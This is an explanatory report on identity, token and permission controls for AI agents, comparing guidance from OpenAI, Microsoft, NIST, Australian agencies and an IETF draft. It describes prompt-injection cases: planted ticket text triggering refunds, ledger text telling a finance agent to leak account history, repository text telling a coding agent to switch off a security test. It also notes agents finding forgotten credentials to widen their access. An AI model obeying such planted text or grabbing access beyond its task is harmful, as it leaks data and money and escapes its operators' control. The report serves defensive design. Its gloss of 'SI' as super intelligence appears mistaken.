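Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, as Drift's did for the thieves. The DPoP standard ties a token to a secret key, and the sender must prove with every request that it holds the key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design paper for the network company Cloudflare, gives this key to the harness and never to the model.

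*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, also forbids giving the model any credentials. This prevents a planted instruction from making the model reveal them.

The check in the third step happens at the resource, the system that holds the money or data. OpenAI distinguishes between a credential that proves which agent is running and permission to do a particular task. It treats neither as permission to use everything a connected tool offers. A support agent with a valid identity could still request a refund on the wrong order, and the payment system is best placed to block it.

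Microsoft's July 2026 advice on setting permissions recommends roles that match small pieces of work, such as reading a knowledge base or drafting a ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing. The agent keeps a minimal role most of the time and gets one with more permissions only while a workflow needs it. Its identity stays the same throughout, because creating a new identity for every task would make it hard to track who owns each agent and when to retire it.

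The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies ask for more proof of identity than OpenAI does. They want organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents, refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and make each agent prove its identity again before every privileged call. A registry would help with forgotten agents, such as the apps behind many of the leaked GitHub keys, but only if someone regularly compares it with what is running, as the agencies also advise.

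### The agent's identity and the user's

An agent can use its user's login, its own account, or a combination in which it has its own identity and the system records whom it is working for. All three publishers want the agent to have its own identity, though using the user's login is often easier to set up.

*Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, and developers running agents on their laptops under their own accounts. The agent can then impersonate the user and has all of the user's access. If a payment goes wrong, the company can't prove whether the employee or the agent made it.

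But an agent with its own account lacks the limit Copilot had, because one account that serves the whole sales team may open everything any member can open.

Combining the two identities avoids most of this problem if the software allows only what both permit. In Silverlock's design, before the task starts, the software limits the agent to actions that the approved task needs and that both the requester and the agent are allowed to take. Suppose a clerk at the retailer can open every order and a folder of staff rotas. The agent's role covers every order but no staff files, and the task covers one ticket. The agent can then open only the order behind that ticket.

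| Arrangement | What a misled agent can reach | Whom the logs name | What cancelling access interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's login | Everything the user can open | The user | The user's own work as well |
| The agent's own account | Everything the account covers, perhaps for many users | The agent, but not who asked | Every task the agent is doing |
| Both, limited to one task | Only what the user, the agent and the task all allow | Both | One task |

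The combined arrangement is the best of the three for an agent that works for a person, but it is also the most demanding, because every system the agent calls has to handle both identities. Microsoft warns that teams often fail to decide which arrangement they are using. After an incident, even complete logs may then show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role, which stalls the investigation.

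Agents that serve several people at once are a harder problem, and Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build complete access control for them. In his example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data but Bob is not. An agent in their shared channel summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question. Answering from that source would leak the data, but limiting the agent to what both can see would make it much less useful to Alice. Reusing an answer prepared for Alice when Bob asks would cause the same leak.

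Silverlock cites a test of simulated office work, CI-Work, in which agents violated privacy in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of cases. Labels like those in FIDES could help if the software compared them with the permissions of whoever was asking. Until such systems exist, a company can run a separate session for each person or limit a shared agent to material that everyone in the channel may read.

### A 60-minute token revoked after 30 minutes

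A token's lifetime limits how long someone can misuse it, and revocation can shorten that time only if the resource detects it. Suppose a thief starts misusing a 60-minute token at minute 10 and staff revoke it at minute 30. The misuse lasts 20 minutes if the resource checks for revocation on every request, but 50 minutes if the resource accepts the token until it expires.

Resources often check tokens without contacting the issuer, using the expiry time and issuer's digital signature that a token can carry. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But revoking a token doesn't change its contents, so the signature still looks valid.

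In general, exposure lasts from the first misuse until the token expires or the revocation reaches the resource, whichever comes first. The table adds variations in which misuse starts at minute 10 and the token is revoked at minute 30.

| Arrangement | When misuse ends | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked on every request | Minute 30 | 20 minutes |
| 60-minute token, with each check stored for 5 minutes | Minute 35 at the latest | Up to 25 minutes |
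| 60-minute token, trusted until expiry | Minute 60 | 50 minutes |
| 15-minute token, stolen by someone who can't renew it | Minute 15 | 5 minutes |
| 15-minute tokens, trusted until expiry and renewed until the revocation | Minute 45 at the latest | Up to 35 minutes |

The last two rows differ because a thief who has copied one short-lived token soon loses access, while an agent following planted instructions still has a legitimate way to renew its tokens. The agent may get a new token just before staff revoke its access. Short lifetimes therefore protect much better against theft than against prompt injection.

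Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The table partly supports this. With 15-minute tokens, access ends within 15 minutes after the issuer stops renewing it, even if no resource checks for revocation. But someone still has to tell the issuer to stop renewing. OpenAI also warns that cutting off new credentials leaves existing ones working, so responders have to account for those separately.

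An eight-hour task needs 32 tokens of 15 minutes each. Before issuing each one, the identity service can check whether the task is still approved and whether the agent's software has changed. Silverlock would not let a renewal extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore a permission that the agent had lost. The drawback of short-lived tokens is that the agent stops working if the identity service is down for more than a few minutes.

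Software that copies ten customer records a second would copy 12,000 in 20 minutes and 30,000 in 50, so short-lived access still needs a narrow scope.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Stopping an agent ends its work but does not invalidate its credentials. Revoking its authority does invalidate them, but the agent may keep running.

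Suppose staff at the retailer see strange refunds and shut down the support agent. The agent had already passed a token to a shipping service to arrange replacements, and that token still works. An attacker who controls the shipping service can keep using the token.

If they revoke the token but leave the agent running, the payment system may still pay the 40 refunds it accepted a minute earlier. The agent also still has its task and may look for another way to finish it. NIST's post warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Connections the agent opened before the revocation may also stay open, so Silverlock has the network close or recheck them.

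The retailer therefore has to do both, and then find out what has already happened. OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop the work, contain the capability involved, repair what changed, and use the incident to improve policy or testing. OpenAI wants companies to rehearse this before they give an agent broad autonomy, with one drill for a compromised tool and another for an attempt to send out sensitive data. Microsoft also asks companies to have a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and to rehearse disabling an agent and undoing its mistakes. Cline's staff, who deleted the wrong token and believed they had finished, might have found the error in such a drill.

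OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority so that other work can continue. This works well when responders know which authority is affected, but in the first hours of a theft they often don't, which is why Drift's email tokens still worked after the first revocation. A company that doesn't yet know would do better to cancel every credential the thief could have reached and restore them one at a time.

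Revoking only one agent's access also depends on each agent having its own credentials. If five agents share one password, the company can't cut off one without stopping all five. Microsoft notes that a shared secret makes revocation slow and incomplete.

### Old permissions and growing ones

A resource that accepts a token until it expires is relying on an old permission decision, and an agent's own software can do the same. In the ticket-handling scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the agent received broad access at start-up and kept using stored permission decisions after an attacker compromised one of its components.

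For example, suppose the agent's software checks at 9:00 whether it may use the account-management tools and stores the approval. At 9:20 the attacker takes over the scheduling component, and at 9:30 staff withdraw the permission. At 9:40 the attacker makes the agent change an account. The software allows the change because it uses the approval stored at 9:00 instead of checking again.

The agencies recommend checking identity and permission centrally for every request. Microsoft adds that each tool should repeat the check rather than assume an earlier system has done it, because a tool that skips it becomes the weak point.

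Repeating the check isn't enough if it tests only whether the agent may use the account tools. If staff had not withdrawn that permission at 9:30, a new check at 9:40 would also have passed. To catch the attack, the check would have to test the specific request, for example by confirming that an open ticket called for a change to that account.

Checking every request centrally also makes the agent depend on one more system. The retailer could reasonably store the central system's answer for a few minutes when the agent reads the returns policy, but check again before every refund. If the central system doesn't respond, the refund should wait.

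The agencies use their procurement scenario to warn about permissions that are too broad and that nobody revisits. An organisation gives an agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

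In this scenario, the agent had broad access from the start. More agents came to trust it over time, so the same access could do more damage in the second year than in the first. A review of only the agent's permissions would have missed this increase in risk.

Microsoft describes the more familiar way an agent's permissions grow. A team gives the agent read access because the first version needs nothing more. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access, usually more than the job requires. Each change looks reasonable, and nobody reviews the combined permissions. Temporary access with no expiry date causes a similar problem because in practice it becomes permanent.

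Permissions can also grow without anyone at the company deciding to expand them. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that could only read until an update added a way to write. OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it, and testing tools together as well as individually.

Silverlock would use activity records to find permissions that an agent doesn't need. If the retailer's agent has never changed a delivery address in thousands of successful runs, the software proposes removing that permission, and a person decides. He is rightly careful about adding permissions, because when the software repeatedly refuses an action, the agent may need more access, or an attacker may be causing the requests to make them look routine.

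### A valid credential can still serve a planted instruction

None of these controls checks why an agent makes a request. If a planted ticket causes the retailer's agent to refund $50 on that ticket's own order, the request passes every credential check.

Some of the agencies' stronger measures don't help here either. The agencies want software to sign commands cryptographically and to prove that an agent is running unmodified code. A misled agent can still sign its commands, and its code is unmodified. The signature proves which agent sent the request, but not whose instruction the agent was following.

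Silverlock describes a case in which narrow access alone would not have been enough. Each night a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It has ten minutes and a short list of permitted actions, including opening a support case with the processor when something doesn't match. An outsider has planted text in a ledger entry that tells the agent to attach the account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, using a permitted action.

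This design stops the leak by changing the agent's permissions during the task. When the processor's report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until the software has closed every route to the processor and its support desk. The agent therefore cannot open a support case after reading the planted text. It can still post the summary, but only in a fixed format with figures and no free text. This is a more selective version of Meta's one-way switch, because it removes particular routes and leaves others open.

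The case is an untested illustration, and the design would make the finance team's work harder. If the agent finds a real mismatch, it can't report the mismatch to the processor in the same task. Somebody has to authorise a new task, and any protected data carried into it keeps its restrictions. Silverlock also acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through any route the software doesn't cover. Cloudflare sells network controls of the sort the design needs.

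OpenAI's example of a coding agent shows another way to limit the damage. A code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may propose both changes, but repository rules block them and the agent has no permission to merge its own work. An attacker could waste the agent's time or leave a harmful proposal for a reviewer to find, but could not change the finished product.

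The objection is therefore correct, but narrow credentials still limit the loss when the agent follows a stranger's instructions, to $50 in the retailer's case. Preventing that loss requires checking information the stranger can't write, such as a carrier's record that the parcel never arrived.

### How far the standards have got

A company that wants to follow this advice can find finished standards for some steps and only drafts or plans for others.

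| Work | Status in December 2026 | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published in January 2020 | A way to swap a token for a narrower one and record who is acting for whom | Which permissions a task needs |
| Model Context Protocol authorisation | Revised on 28 July 2026 | OAuth protection for tool servers that agents reach over the web | Rules for each tool and what the agent may ask of it |
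| IETF draft on agent authentication | A working group adopted it by September 2026 | A way to combine existing standards for agents | How to turn a task into permissions |
| NIST identity project | Planned | A summary of comments and a resource hub | The example system and practical guide |

OAuth token exchange provides the second step of the access life cycle. The new token can name the agent as the current actor and keep a record of earlier actors, which supports the combined identity described above. But Silverlock points out that the company's policy still determines how narrow the new token is. A badly configured service could exchange a broad token for another broad one and still comply with the standard.

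DPoP, published in 2023, has a similar gap. The proof sent with each request covers the request's web address and type, but not its contents. Requests for a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund sent to the same address could therefore carry equally valid proofs, so the payment system has to check the amount itself.

The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth, so a tool server can require a valid token before it responds. The protocol's authorisation rules don't define which of the server's tools a particular task may use, or what details it may pass to them. The harness or the tool server has to enforce those limits, and a company that connects ten servers may find that each enforces them differently.

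Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software with its own identity, and apply standards that companies already use for other software instead of inventing a new protocol. Each agent gets one stable identifier, and its credentials must expire. OpenAI's August guide cites their text as an individual draft, but the IETF group working on workload identity had adopted and renamed it by 9 September. The group will now develop the draft, which isn't yet a standard. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, so the draft and OpenAI's guide are not independent support for each other.

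The draft leaves out the hardest step, which is deciding what permissions a task requires. An agent usually receives its task in ordinary language, such as "sort out this customer's complaint". Kasselman and colleagues expect the permissions to be decided before the agent asks for access, but they put the method outside their scope. If a model chooses the permissions after reading the complaint, a stranger's text could influence them as well as the agent's actions. Silverlock's answer is to have people approve a template for each kind of task in advance, which suits a refund agent better than a general assistant.

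NIST's identity project is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how companies should identify agents, delegate authority to them and revoke their keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). Galluzzo, one of the four authors, reports more than 600 formal responses in the description of his November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but still calls the project "planned".

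*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), summarises the comments. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The NCCoE says it will publish a project description later. The eventual guide should show working examples built from commercial products, which would be more useful to most companies than another list of principles.

Booth and colleagues plan to exclude outside agents from untrusted sources from the guide, at least at first. They also plan to exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to a model to answer from. Copilot worked largely in this way during EchoLeak, so a similar assistant might fall outside the guide even though it can expose a company's most sensitive files.

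In January, CAISI, which is part of NIST, opened a separate, broader inquiry into agent security with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and support for standards.

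Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent round-up of more than 80 of the responses, reports that many respondents wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, with limited permissions and revocation fast enough to keep up with software. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, called identity an underexamined part of agent security. Some of the companies that asked for stronger agent identity, including Okta, sell identity products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

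The most common request in the round-up was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a separate one for agents. But Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't cover harm by an agent that was authorised to act. This could delay revocation, because an agent that misuses its own valid credentials may not trigger a company's response plan if the plan starts only when someone gains unauthorised access.

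### Low-risk tasks only, or gradual expansion

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what companies buy agents to do, including Copilot searching an employee's mail, Agentforce reading customer accounts and the retailer's agent opening orders.

The rest of their guidance is less strict. The agencies recommend giving agents more access and independence in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. They also recommend that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, so they presumably expect agents to take some. They probably mean that companies should start with low-risk tasks and keep to those until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The standards are not yet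 mature, so that condition has not been met.

OpenAI lets each company decide when it is ready. Before giving an agent more access or autonomy, the company should:

- describe how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, and what could influence its decisions
- decide which sensitive actions need approval
- understand the additional authority and confirm that someone has approved it
- make sure that monitoring and recovery will still work after the change

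These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI sets no thresholds for them. A company could meet all four after two weeks without a known incident or after two years, and the managers who want the expansion may be the ones who judge the evidence. A period without known incidents is also weak evidence that an agent that reads strangers' text is safe, because attackers may not have tried yet, and a successful attack like those in the Arena may leave no sign that the user can see.

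OpenAI sells agents and gains when companies use them more widely. The agencies are responsible for national security and lose nothing when a retailer answers its customers more slowly, so they have reason to be more cautious than a retailer. They also suggest that companies consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent, which a vendor has little reason to mention.

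The agencies' starting point looks better for agents that read untrusted content and can take irreversible actions, such as sending out data. But "low-risk" is a poor guide if it describes only the task. At Cline, sorting public bug reports would have passed as a low-risk, non-sensitive task, even though the agent's machine shared a cache with a job that held publishing tokens. Assessing the harm still possible after enforced controls, as OpenAI does, would have drawn attention to the shared cache.

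One way to combine the two approaches is to use OpenAI's measure to decide what counts as low-risk. With a broad 30-day token, the retailer's agent is clearly too dangerous. With a token for one order and a payment system that checks each refund, it can lose at most $50 on a ticket and disclose one customer's order. The agencies might still object, because that order includes a home address.
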